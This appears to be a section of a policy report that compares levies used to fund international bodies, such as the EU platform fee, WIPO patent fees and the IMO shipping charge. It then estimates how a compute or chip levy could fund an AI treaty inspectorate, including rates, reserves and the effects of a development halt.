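Companies must pay by 31 December, so the Commission has the money before the work begins. Treaty bodies that wait months for their dues would benefit from the same rule. Every company met the deadline in 2025. In 2024, only Meta was late, by eight days, and it paid interest.

Meta and TikTok had by then challenged their first bills in court. On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled both companies' fee decisions for 2023 because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the decisions themselves. The law required it to use a delegated act, a kind of regulation that the European Parliament or the member states can block (Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission's decisions setting the supervisory fee* (2025)). The Commission had relied in particular on data from the outside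 firms SensorTower and Similarweb, according to the General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025).

The court found nothing wrong with the duty to pay. It kept the annulled decisions in force for up to 12 months after the judgments become final, to give the Commission time to correct its method. The Commission appealed against the Meta ruling on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*. It also appealed against the TikTok ruling. Both appeals were still open in March 2026, so the 12 months had not begun.

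Google has since sued over the 2024 fee too, and Amazon, Zalando and the pornography site Stripchat have sued over the 2025 fee. They object to the user counts and the use of a whole group's profits to calculate the limit on the fee, among other things, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026). The sums are small for most of these companies. Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024, Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) reports, or about 19% of that year's total. But the fee is charged every year, so a company that gets the method changed saves money for as long as the law is in force.

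The lawsuits have not interrupted the Commission's income, because companies must pay the charge while their challenges are pending. An AI treaty should include the same rule. It should also set out the method for measuring the levy base in the text that member states ratify, since the Commission lost in court for putting its method in the wrong legal instrument.

The fee has not solved the Commission's hiring problem. In 2025 the Commission recruited 80 people for this work, but later than planned, and spent 28% less on staff than it had forecast. The delay and lower spending on other items produced a surplus of €15.7 million, which will reduce the estimate for 2027. Secure funding is evidently not enough if recruitment is as slow as it is at the EU AI Office.

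The Commission also has advantages that a treaty secretariat would lack. It can fine the companies it supervises, EU courts can enforce its decisions, and the companies want access to a rich market. A secretariat would depend on each member state to make the levy binding in national law.

### Airline tickets, carbon credits and patents

The table sets out five other charges, one of which has never taken effect.

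| Charge | Who pays | Base | Who collects | Who sets the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline ticket levy for Unitaid | Passengers | Flights from participating countries | National authorities, through airlines | Each country |
| Carbon-credit share for the Adaptation Fund | Developers of emission-cutting projects | 2% of the credits issued | The UN registry that issues them | Parties to the climate treaties |
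| International patent fee | Patent applicants | Each application | Mostly national patent offices | Member states |
| Chemical weapons verification | States that possess the weapons | Cost of the inspections | The OPCW | The treaty makes the possessor bear the cost |
| Proposed shipping charge | Ship operators | Emissions above a limit | A new international fund | Member states |

Unitaid, founded in 2006, pays for better access to treatments for diseases such as HIV and malaria. France was its leading early funder and introduced a levy on airline tickets that year. Economy passengers paid €1 for a flight within Europe and €4 for a longer one, while those in business or first class paid €10 or €40. Only a few other countries, including Chile and South Korea, adopted their own levies. The French levy raised more than €1 billion in its first decade. The French state collects the money and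 decides how much to pass on to Unitaid. In March 2025 France almost tripled the lowest rate, to €7.40, and kept the extra money for its general budget.

The Adaptation Fund helps poor countries cope with climate change. Under the Kyoto Protocol, projects that cut emissions in developing countries earned carbon credits, which companies in richer countries could buy. The UN registry kept 2% of the credits from most projects, and the fund sold them. Developers could not pay late or refuse, because the registry took its share before they received theirs. But the price of a credit fell from about €20 in 2008 to less than €1 by the end of 2012, and credit sales have raised only about $200 million in total.

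The fund was meant to avoid dependence on donors, but the collapse in the price has left it relying mainly on donations. In 2021 governments pledged a record $356 million. In November 2026 six donors pledged about $50 million, according to Sustainability Online's *Adaptation Fund mobilises $50 million in new pledges at COP31* (2026).

Patent applicants have been a more dependable source of income. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency in Geneva, lets inventors seek protection in many countries with one application. The basic fee is 1,330 Swiss francs, and an applicant who doesn't pay loses the application. WIPO received about 273,900 applications in 2024, which would bring in 364 million francs at the basic fee, before discounts and charges for extra pages. These fees provide about three-quarters of its income, while dues from member states provide only a few per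 cent. Applications fell in 2023 for the first time in 14 years, but by less than 2%.

About 45% of the applications in 2024 came from China and the United States, close to the two countries' combined share of the IAEA's regular budget. WIPO depends less on their governments because its money comes from tens of thousands of applicants seeking patents. But governments still control its spending. In 2015 the United States opposed WIPO's budget because patent fees were subsidising a separate register of regional product names.

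### Charging states for their own inspections

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's possessor-pays rule, the OPCW bills states destroying chemical weapons for costs such as inspectors' salaries and travel. These states paid, but often late, a problem the US Congress's audit office reported in 2002. The OPCW had also overestimated its income and planned more inspections than it could carry out. The United States and Russia, which had by far the largest stocks, were also major contributors to the regular budget. When they reimbursed inspections late, the OPCW had less cash for inspecting chemical plants elsewhere.

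An inspectorate that bills a state after inspecting it is in effect lending it money until the state pays. An AI treaty could require a deposit before each year's inspections, as the EU does with its platform fee. The treaty would also need another way to cover the costs of parties that can't pay. Syria said in 2013 that it could not afford to destroy its chemical weapons, and other governments met most of the cost through trust funds.

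This income was meant to be temporary. The United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in July 2023, and the OPCW then had little left to bill for except work on weapons that Japan had abandoned in China. Regular dues have to cover almost all of the OPCW's remaining work. An AI inspectorate's inspections, by contrast, would continue for as long as data centres operated.

### The postponed shipping charge

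The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, came close to adopting a much larger charge. In April 2025 its members approved the Net-Zero Framework, which set two limits on emissions from ships' fuel. Operators that exceeded either limit would have to buy "remedial units" at $100 or $380 per tonne, depending on the limit. The money would go to a fund, partly to help developing countries move to cleaner shipping.

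After approval, the framework still had to be adopted. Before the adoption meeting in October 2025, the United States threatened the framework's supporters with visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions. The members then voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

They did not adopt it in 2026 either, and never took the postponed vote. On 4 December they deferred the decision for a second time, although most countries backed the core design (World Resources Institute, *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs*, 2026). The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, argued that forcing a decision would make later work on rules and verification harder (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026). Negotiators will start on a new text in April 2027. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest,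 two years later than planned.

The new text may not contain much of a levy. Under an outline that members approved in December, operators could invest in cleaner shipping instead of paying into the fund, and earn a return. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) points out that companies could then profit from missing their targets. The EU had already signalled in September that it could accept a deal without a central fund, according to Shipping Telegraph's *IMO's Net-Zero Framework heads for December as states still divided*. Negotiations can therefore remove the revenue from an industry charge even if the charge formally remains.

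Several opposing delegations also argued that mandatory contributions fall outside the part of the pollution treaty that the framework would amend, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). An AI treaty could avoid that dispute by authorising a levy in its original text, even if the rate started at zero.

### Why some charges are more dependable

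The oil funds and the European Commission first decide how much money they need and then calculate each payer's bill. The Adaptation Fund received a fixed percentage, and UNMOVIC a fixed share of Iraq's oil revenue, so their income depended on what those shares were worth. Suppose a secretariat needs €100 million a year and its levy base shrinks by 40%. At a fixed rate, its income would fall to €60 million. If it fixed the total instead, it would still receive €100 million, but the rate would rise by two-thirds. The remaining companies would complain, and some might move to countries outside the treaty. A treaty could limit how fast the rate may rise and provide a reserve to cover the shortfall.

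With direct billing, companies' payments don't pass through national treasuries. Oil companies pay the 1992 Fund this way, whereas a French budget law can redirect the ticket levy. Governments still report which companies must pay, and their courts must enforce unpaid bills. But a government would have to break the treaty openly to stop these payments, while it can delay its own dues by leaving them out of a budget.

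It also helps if payers get something they want. Patent applicants get a place in the queue, and oil companies get a predictable way to settle claims that might otherwise go to court. AI developers might see an inspectorate only as a cost. If the treaty required approval for large training runs, the secretariat could refuse to start a review until the developer had paid. That would work as well as WIPO's rule, but it would also give the secretariat a financial reason to attract applications and perhaps to approve them. The fee should therefore be the same whether the secretariat approves or rejects the application.

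A body that depends on an industry's money may come to serve that industry, a problem known as capture. Critics have long accused WIPO of favouring patent owners. At the oil funds, member states control the finances and the companies have no vote, according to IOPC Funds' *1992 Fund Financial Review 2024* (2026). Industry groups can speak at meetings, though. In November 2025 the members discussed how a tanker should prove that its tanks are free of oil. This proof helps decide whether the fund has to pay after a spill. Groups representing shipowners, insurers and oil companies argued for particular wording, and the members adopted a compromise that included a phrase from the shipowners.

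Some evidence suggests that regulators can act against companies that fund them. By the end of 2025 the European Commission had opened 19 formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act, and that December it fined the social network X €120 million. The companies can't reduce its budget by refusing to cooperate, because the law sets the fee they pay and they don't choose how the Commission spends it. A levy that a few AI developers could renegotiate each year would give them much more influence.

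Even a well-designed levy might have very few payers. If three companies provided most of the money, a merger, a bankruptcy or one lost court case could leave a large shortfall. The oil funds can spread a loss across companies in 59 countries and territories. An AI secretariat with fewer payers would need a larger reserve or regular dues as a backup.

### The case against earmarking

Finance ministries usually dislike earmarking a tax for one purpose. They object mainly that the tax's yield does not depend on how much the service needs. In a boom the service gets more than it can use well, and in a slump it has to cut work that may still be essential. Earmarking also protects old programmes from comparison with new ones. If every ministry had its own tax, a government could not move money from roads to hospitals when an epidemic began.

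Supporters of earmarking reply that this flexibility makes a promise to fund an independent body unreliable, because a government that can move money to hospitals can also take it away from inspectors who have embarrassed it. The economist James Buchanan argued in 1963 that earmarking also helps voters, because they can see the price of each service and judge whether it is worth paying. Companies may accept a charge more readily when they know the money won't go into the general budget.

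The objection is strong against a fixed-rate levy such as the carbon-credit share, but much weaker against the EU's platform fee, because the Commission publishes its costs each year and credits any surplus to the companies. The law also limits what the fee can pay for. In 2025 the Commission spent another €3.6 million from the general EU budget on related work, such as monitoring national laws. Finance ministries might accept an AI levy on similar terms, especially if it replaced part of their dues. They would still lose a means of controlling the secretariat, and some governments would oppose the levy for that reason alone.

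### Levies that governments never adopted

Bodies funded by existing charges publish accounts, but a rejected proposal may be recorded only briefly in the minutes of a meeting. A list of working levies therefore makes this kind of funding look easier to obtain than it is. Most of the levies on such a list are also ones that payers could easily afford. The oil funds charge pence per tonne and the Commission charges at most 0.05% of profits, so their excellent collection rates are poor evidence of how companies would respond to a much larger charge.

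The Commission had no plans for a similar fee under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for the largest technology companies, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee*. In the United States, the law behind the Helms-Biden agreement made payment of American arrears to the UN conditional on the UN not taxing Americans. Any levy that an international secretariat collected directly from American AI companies would probably meet the same opposition in Congress.

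The shipping charge is the best recent test of whether governments would agree to a large levy. Most states supported its design, and shipowners wanted one worldwide rule to replace several regional carbon charges, as Ship & Bunker's *ICS Expresses Disappointment Over Lack of Deal on Net-Zero Framework* (2026) reports. But opposition led by the United States and Saudi Arabia has delayed the charge twice. Under an AI treaty, many of the companies with the largest bills would be based in the United States.

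## What a compute levy could raise and how it could fail

No government or international body has yet imposed a levy on companies' computing to pay for international AI inspections. The evidence on whether one could work consists of proposals, an American charge on chips sold to China, and calculations. On 2026 figures, a very low rate would pay for a large inspectorate. But some versions of the levy would lose most of their income as soon as a treaty stopped companies from building data centres.

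### What the proposals would pay for

Most plans to tax AI would raise money for national governments, and none of those described here would fund a treaty body. Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reports that US Senator Mark Kelly wants AI companies to pay into a federal fund for workers, and that OpenAI has suggested governments explore taxes on automated labour. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public investment fund. Virginia's lawmakers have approved a tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, which Faivre and Cen, in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), believe is the first of its kind in America.

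Economists have mostly studied how governments could make up the income tax they would lose if AI replaced workers. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. If a customer's tokens cost $1 and the tax were 10%, the AI company would owe the government of the customer's country 10 cents. The cloud company running the model would check the token count. The economists Korinek and Lockwood argue that such a tax should fall only on final consumers, so that it doesn't discourage investment.

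In *The Intelligence Dividend*, Valenti (2026) suggests a royalty of $2 to $5 per megawatt-hour on AI data centres above 25 megawatts, which would eventually help pay every citizen a dividend. Valenti expects it to raise $1 billion to $5 billion a year worldwide by 2030. The upper figure looks too high. Raising $5 billion at $5 per megawatt-hour would require charging for 1,000 terawatt-hours, but the International Energy Agency expects all data centres, including those that don't run AI, to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030.

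Other supporters of a compute tax want to slow AI down. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, concedes that the tax might make sense for people who want less AI. But a tax high enough to slow development would be a poor way to fund inspectors, because it would raise less money the more it slowed development.

The proposal closest to funding international oversight comes from Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*. It copies the EU's market for carbon permits:

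1. A regulator decides which training runs are high-stakes and caps the total computation they may use.
2. Developers buy permits for that computation at auction and can trade them.
3. Independent evaluators give each developer a risk multiplier. A developer with a multiplier of 1.5 needs permits for one and a half times the computation it uses.
4. Random audits and rising penalties discourage cheating.

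The auctions would help pay for audits and testing in countries that can't afford their own. The same money could pay for an international inspectorate, though Christoph does not propose one. But the income would be unpredictable. Prices in the EU's carbon market crashed in its early years because governments had issued too many permits. If a treaty set the cap at zero, there would be no permits to auction.

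Faivre and Cen also argue that a tax on the AI industry could fund its regulators, as fees on tobacco companies help fund American tobacco regulation. They have national agencies in mind, and they warn that the money may be spent elsewhere unless the law reserves it for oversight.

### The American charge on chips for China

The United States already takes a share of some AI chip sales. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, then allowed the sales after Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. The Tax Policy Center said this was in effect an export tax and appeared to be unconstitutional, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

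The government has since changed the legal form. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to China, and AMD its MI325X, for a 25% fee. The Commerce Department issued an export rule to carry this out in January 2026, according to JD Supra. Trump also imposed a 25% import duty on certain advanced chips, set out in the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The duty exempts chips for American data centres, research and most other domestic uses. It applies to chips that enter the United States on their way to China, according to the National Law Review, and importers can't reclaim it when the chips leave.

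The charge therefore looks like an import tax but works much like an export tax. Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* points out that the proclamation overlaps in scope with the export rule but does not mention the connection. *Trump Hit With Explosive Claim After Secret Testimony* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Representative Gregory Meeks alleges Nvidia's top lawyer objected to the first arrangement and the administration designed the second to get around the Constitution. This is one congressman's account of a closed-door interview.

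The duty has no end date and was apparently still in force in December 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress he would like it lowered. Senior Democrats on the congressional tax committees have opened an investigation into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*.

The Commerce Department has approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to Chinese companies, according to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026). If Nvidia had sold them all at an assumed $30,000 each, the charge would have raised about $4.4 billion. The real figure is probably much lower, because approved chips may not be sold. Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre computing in China, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up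 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026).

The charge shows that a customs service can collect money from a chip maker with very little administration, but it is a bad model for setting a rate. According to Huang, Trump first asked for 50%, Huang offered 15%, and Trump then decided on 25%. The money also goes to the US government, which has no obligation to spend it on oversight.

### Five possible bases

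A levy needs a base that the secretariat can measure and that companies can't easily avoid. The table compares five possible bases. Its entries on payers and costs are estimates.

| Base | Measurement | Payers | Main way to avoid it | Who probably bears the cost | Value to inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | Easy, from invoices and serial numbers | A few chip companies | Make chips for one's own use | Chip makers while chips are scarce, later buyers | High: shows where new chips went |
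| Installed chips | Harder, needs a full inventory | Hundreds of operators | Hide chips | Operators and their customers | Very high: inspectors need the same inventory |
| Electricity | Easy in total, hard to separate AI from other work | Hundreds of operators | Split sites or generate power privately | Operators and their customers | Moderate: helps to check declared chips |
| Training computation | Hard without access to logs | A dozen or so developers | Split or under-report training runs | Developers and their investors | High, but only for declared runs |
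| Company revenue | Easy in total, hard for AI's share | Dozens of companies | Bundle AI with other products | Mostly customers | Low |

Chip sales are the easiest thing to levy to start with, because TSMC makes most advanced chips and only a few companies design them. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after production costs, so it could absorb a small levy. But Google and Amazon also design chips for their own data centres. A levy on sales would miss those chips, so it should instead apply to every chip that leaves the factory and be calculated from a standard value.

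Smuggling would reduce revenue from a levy on new chips less than revenue from a yearly fee on installed ones. The levy would be collected at the factory, before a chip could be smuggled, but a smuggled chip's new owner would never pay the yearly fee. Representative Jim Himes called China's chip supply chains "really really leaky," according to ABC News' *Nvidia general counsel faces questions from lawmakers about export controls* (2026).

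A fee on installed chips fits best with inspections. *What role can compute play in AI governance*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, describes a report that recommends an international chip registry. The secretariat could use the registry both for billing and for choosing which serial numbers to check. But the treaty would have to name one payer for each chip. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, for example, one group of companies owns the buildings, Crusoe operates the site, Oracle supplies the chips and OpenAI rents the computing power, according to Valenti.

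Valenti's royalty deals with this by charging whoever holds the electricity account. The companies at the Abilene campus keep changing, but the meter stays in place. At $2 per megawatt-hour, the campus would pay $18 million to $20 million a year, about 4% of its power bill. Utilities already record total electricity use, but Faivre and Cen point out that it is hard to tell how much goes to AI. Some data centres also generate their own power, so inspectors would have to install or check the meters there themselves.

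Training computation is the worst tax base for funding the secretariat. More efficient methods would lower the levy a company owes without reducing the need for inspections. Irwin and colleagues give the example of a company that halves the operations its model needs for a task and so halves its tax. A treaty like MIRI's would also prohibit the largest training runs, which would remove most of the tax base.

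Revenue would be a steadier base for a levy during a halt, because companies could still sell access to existing models. But a company that sells AI as part of an office package can choose how much of the price to attribute to AI. Tokens are easier to count than revenue, but Valenti estimates that the price of a given level of AI ability falls about tenfold each year, so a fixed charge per token would soon exceed the token's price. A tax on very high profits, which Valenti also proposes, would raise nothing until a company earned about $275 billion in a year.

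### The rate in 2026

A levy has to cover the year's budget and a payment into a reserve:

rate = (budget + reserve) ÷ (base × share collected)

The share collected is the part of the total bill that companies actually pay.

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The total is about $740 billion at the upper end. A 0.1% levy on that spending would raise about $740 million if all four paid in full. That is about 1.6 times the IAEA's regular budget, which is roughly €400 million, or $460 million at an assumed $1.15 to the euro.

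The force of 800 inspectors costed earlier at €550 million a year would need about $633 million. Adding a tenth for the reserve brings the total to $696 million. If the companies paid 90% of what they owed, the rate would be:

$696 million ÷ ($740 billion × 0.9) ≈ 0.10%

Much of this spending goes on things other than AI chips, including land, buildings, power equipment and, at Amazon, warehouses. In its latest quarter Nvidia sold $60.1 billion of data-centre products to the largest cloud companies. At that pace it would sell them $240 billion a year, about a third of the four companies' planned spending, although they also use other chips. If the levy applied only to the half of the $740 billion most closely related to AI, the rate would have to double to about 0.2% to raise the same amount.

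A yearly fee on installed chips requires an estimate of how many there are. NVIDIA reported quarterly data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, up 110% from a year earlier. If those sales had always grown at that pace, they would total about $640 billion. At an assumed price of $20,000 per H100-equivalent, including networking equipment, that is 32 million H100-equivalents. Some older chips are no longer in use, but other companies also make chips, so 30 million is a reasonable round number. The true figure could be half or twice that.

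The electricity estimate starts from Christoph's figures for all data centres, which used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024. If their use grows at a steady rate to 945 in 2030, it would reach about 546 in 2026. If AI accounts for a third of that, the levy's base is 182 terawatt-hours. The table shows the rate each charge would need to raise $696 million if 90% of the money owed is collected.

| Base | Estimated size in 2026 | Charge needed |
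|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of four companies | $740 billion | 0.10% |
| Nvidia's data-centre sales, at the latest quarter's pace | $430 billion | 0.18% |
| Installed chips | 30 million H100-equivalents | $26 each per year |
| Electricity for AI | 182 terawatt-hours | $4.25 per megawatt-hour |

All four charges are small. A fee of $26 is about a thousandth of what an H100-equivalent costs. It would also give operators little added reason to hide chips, since hiding 10,000 of them would save only $260,000 a year.

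### What happens in a halt

These rates are based on companies continuing to build. A treaty that halted the development of more powerful models would probably reduce their spending sharply. If spending fell by 80%, a levy of 0.1% would raise about $148 million instead of $740 million. The fall might be smaller because companies could still run existing models, but nobody knows how much of the present boom depends on companies expecting better ones.

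The inspectors' work might grow at the same time, as they searched for existing chips and enforced the halt. Companies in financial trouble might also stop paying. The table shows how these problems together would affect a levy on capital spending.

| Situation | Money needed | Base | Share collected | Rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 plans | $696 million | $740 billion | 90% | 0.10% |
| Spending falls by 80% | $696 million | $148 billion | 90% | 0.52% |
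| Inspections also cost 50% more | $1,044 million | $148 billion | 90% | 0.78% |
| More companies also fail to pay | $1,044 million | $148 billion | 60% | 1.18% |

Even the last rate is not enormous, but it is more than eleven times the first. The companies would have to pay it just as they were losing business because of the treaty.

Revenue from a fee on installed chips would fall much more slowly, because a halt does not remove the chips companies already own. Suppose operators bought no new chips and retired 15% of their stock each year. A fee set to raise $696 million before the halt would raise about $592 million in the first year, $427 million in the third and $309 million in the fifth. The real decline would probably be slower, because companies would still buy some chips and would keep old ones longer if they couldn't easily replace them. Revenue would also track the inspectors'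 workload more closely, since fewer chips eventually mean fewer checks.

The secretariat would not have a complete register of chips at the beginning, so it could start with a levy on new chips and move to a yearly fee as the register filled up. It would have to make the change before a halt, or it would spend the first years of the halt relying on a levy unsuited to it.

### Collecting the money

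A levy would cost least to collect from chip makers because there are so few of them. But collecting from TSMC would be diplomatically difficult, since Taiwan is not a member of the UN and China would object to its joining a treaty as a state. Billing the companies that design the chips would avoid this problem. However, most of the money would come from American companies, and Congress has opposed UN taxes on Americans before.

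National governments already have tax offices, auditors and courts. Faivre and Cen count this as one of the main advantages of taxing AI, because a government could start quickly. But a treasury could withhold the money from the secretariat, just as it can withhold dues. As a compromise, national law could require companies to pay the secretariat directly, as oil importers pay the spill funds, and tax offices would step in only when a company doesn't pay.

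States outside the treaty would create two gaps. Companies could build data centres there, and those states' own chip makers would owe nothing. A levy at the factory would largely close the first gap, because a member's chip maker would pay on every chip, including exports to non-members. Belfield (2025) proposes going further with a Secure Chips Agreement, a non-proliferation regime for advanced chips that would build on existing export controls. Neither the levy nor the agreement would cover Chinese chips if China stayed out.

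A low rate would give companies little reason to move. A levy of 0.1% on a $10 billion data centre would be a one-time payment of $10 million. Valenti calculates that a royalty of $2 per megawatt-hour is 20 to 50 times smaller than ordinary regional differences in power prices.

### A reserve, a cap and a minimum from dues

The choice of base largely determines how big a reserve the secretariat needs. In the halt described above, with the budget still at $633 million, a levy on capital spending would fall about $1.5 billion short over three years, and a fee on installed chips about $380 million short. Saving $63 million a year, the secretariat would need about 23 years to build a reserve that covers the first shortfall and about six to build one that covers the second.

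Dues could further reduce the reserve the secretariat needs. If member states guaranteed half the budget, the chip fee would only have to cover the other half and the payment into the reserve. The shortfall over the three years would then be about $120 million, which the secretariat could save in two years. But the dues would have to be a legal minimum that members paid even in good years, because governments that had paid nothing for a decade would be slow to start again in a crisis.

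A cap on the rate would reassure companies that a halt would not expose them to unlimited bills. If a levy on capital spending could never exceed 0.3%, it would raise about $400 million after the 80% fall, and member states would have to find the remaining $233 million. The treaty should state in advance how they would divide that shortfall, because otherwise the cap would only move the dispute from companies to governments.

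Limits on each payer's share also matter. Amazon accounts for about 30% of the $740 billion, a larger share than the United States pays of the UN's regular budget. All four companies are American, so a levy on them alone would make the secretariat depend on one country's courts and Congress more than any existing scale of dues does. The levy should therefore cover Chinese companies from the start, even if their spending is harder to verify.

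Neither the companies nor the inspectors should set the rate. Companies would bargain it down, as Huang did with Trump, and inspectors would benefit from a bigger budget. Member states could approve the budget, an outside auditor could certify the size of the levy base, and the treaty's formula would set the rate. Because the budget would be fixed, a higher chip count would lower everyone's rate without bringing the secretariat more money, which would protect inspectors from the accusation that they had exaggerated the count to raise funds. For the same reason, fines for hiding chips should reduce the next year's bills.

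### Objections

Economists generally dislike taxes on business inputs because they distort how companies work. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* argues that a compute tax would harm productivity and quotes a Brookings study that compares it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Albrecht considers a compute tax about as bad as a tax can be by the usual standards of public finance.

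These criticisms are persuasive against a high tax, but the harm shrinks quickly as the rate falls. A standard approximation is:

lost value ≈ ½ × elasticity × rate² × base

Elasticity is the percentage by which spending falls when its cost rises by 1%. If it equals 1, a levy of 0.1% on $740 billion would destroy about $370,000 of value a year. A 25% tax would destroy about $23 billion, although the formula is less accurate at high rates. For a small levy, companies' accounting and legal fees would probably exceed the value destroyed. Critics can reasonably reply that small taxes tend to grow, which is another argument for capping the levy in the treaty.

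Another complaint is that computing is a poor measure of danger. Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm", and a hospital would pay the same fee for its chips as a weapons laboratory. That would be a serious flaw if the levy were meant to discourage dangerous AI, but it matters much less if the levy is meant to fund inspectors, because they have to count the hospital's chips too.

The difficulty with dues is that a government can easily withhold them, so a levy may be needed even though the United States and China could easily afford their dues.

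The hardest objection to answer is that the United States could block the levy. It threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies, as Irwin and colleagues acknowledge, and it has helped delay the shipping charge twice. They suggest that a coalition of willing countries could act, and point out that the EU passed its AI Act despite American opposition. But the EU was regulating its own market, while a levy on chip makers would need the support of the countries where those companies are based.

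A coalition could still charge for chips on its own territory. If it hosted 15% of the world's stock and collected 90% of a $26 fee, it would raise about $105 million a year, or three-quarters of the CTBTO's 2025 budget. That would pay for about 130 inspectors with their equipment and support staff, but they could visit only the coalition's own data centres.
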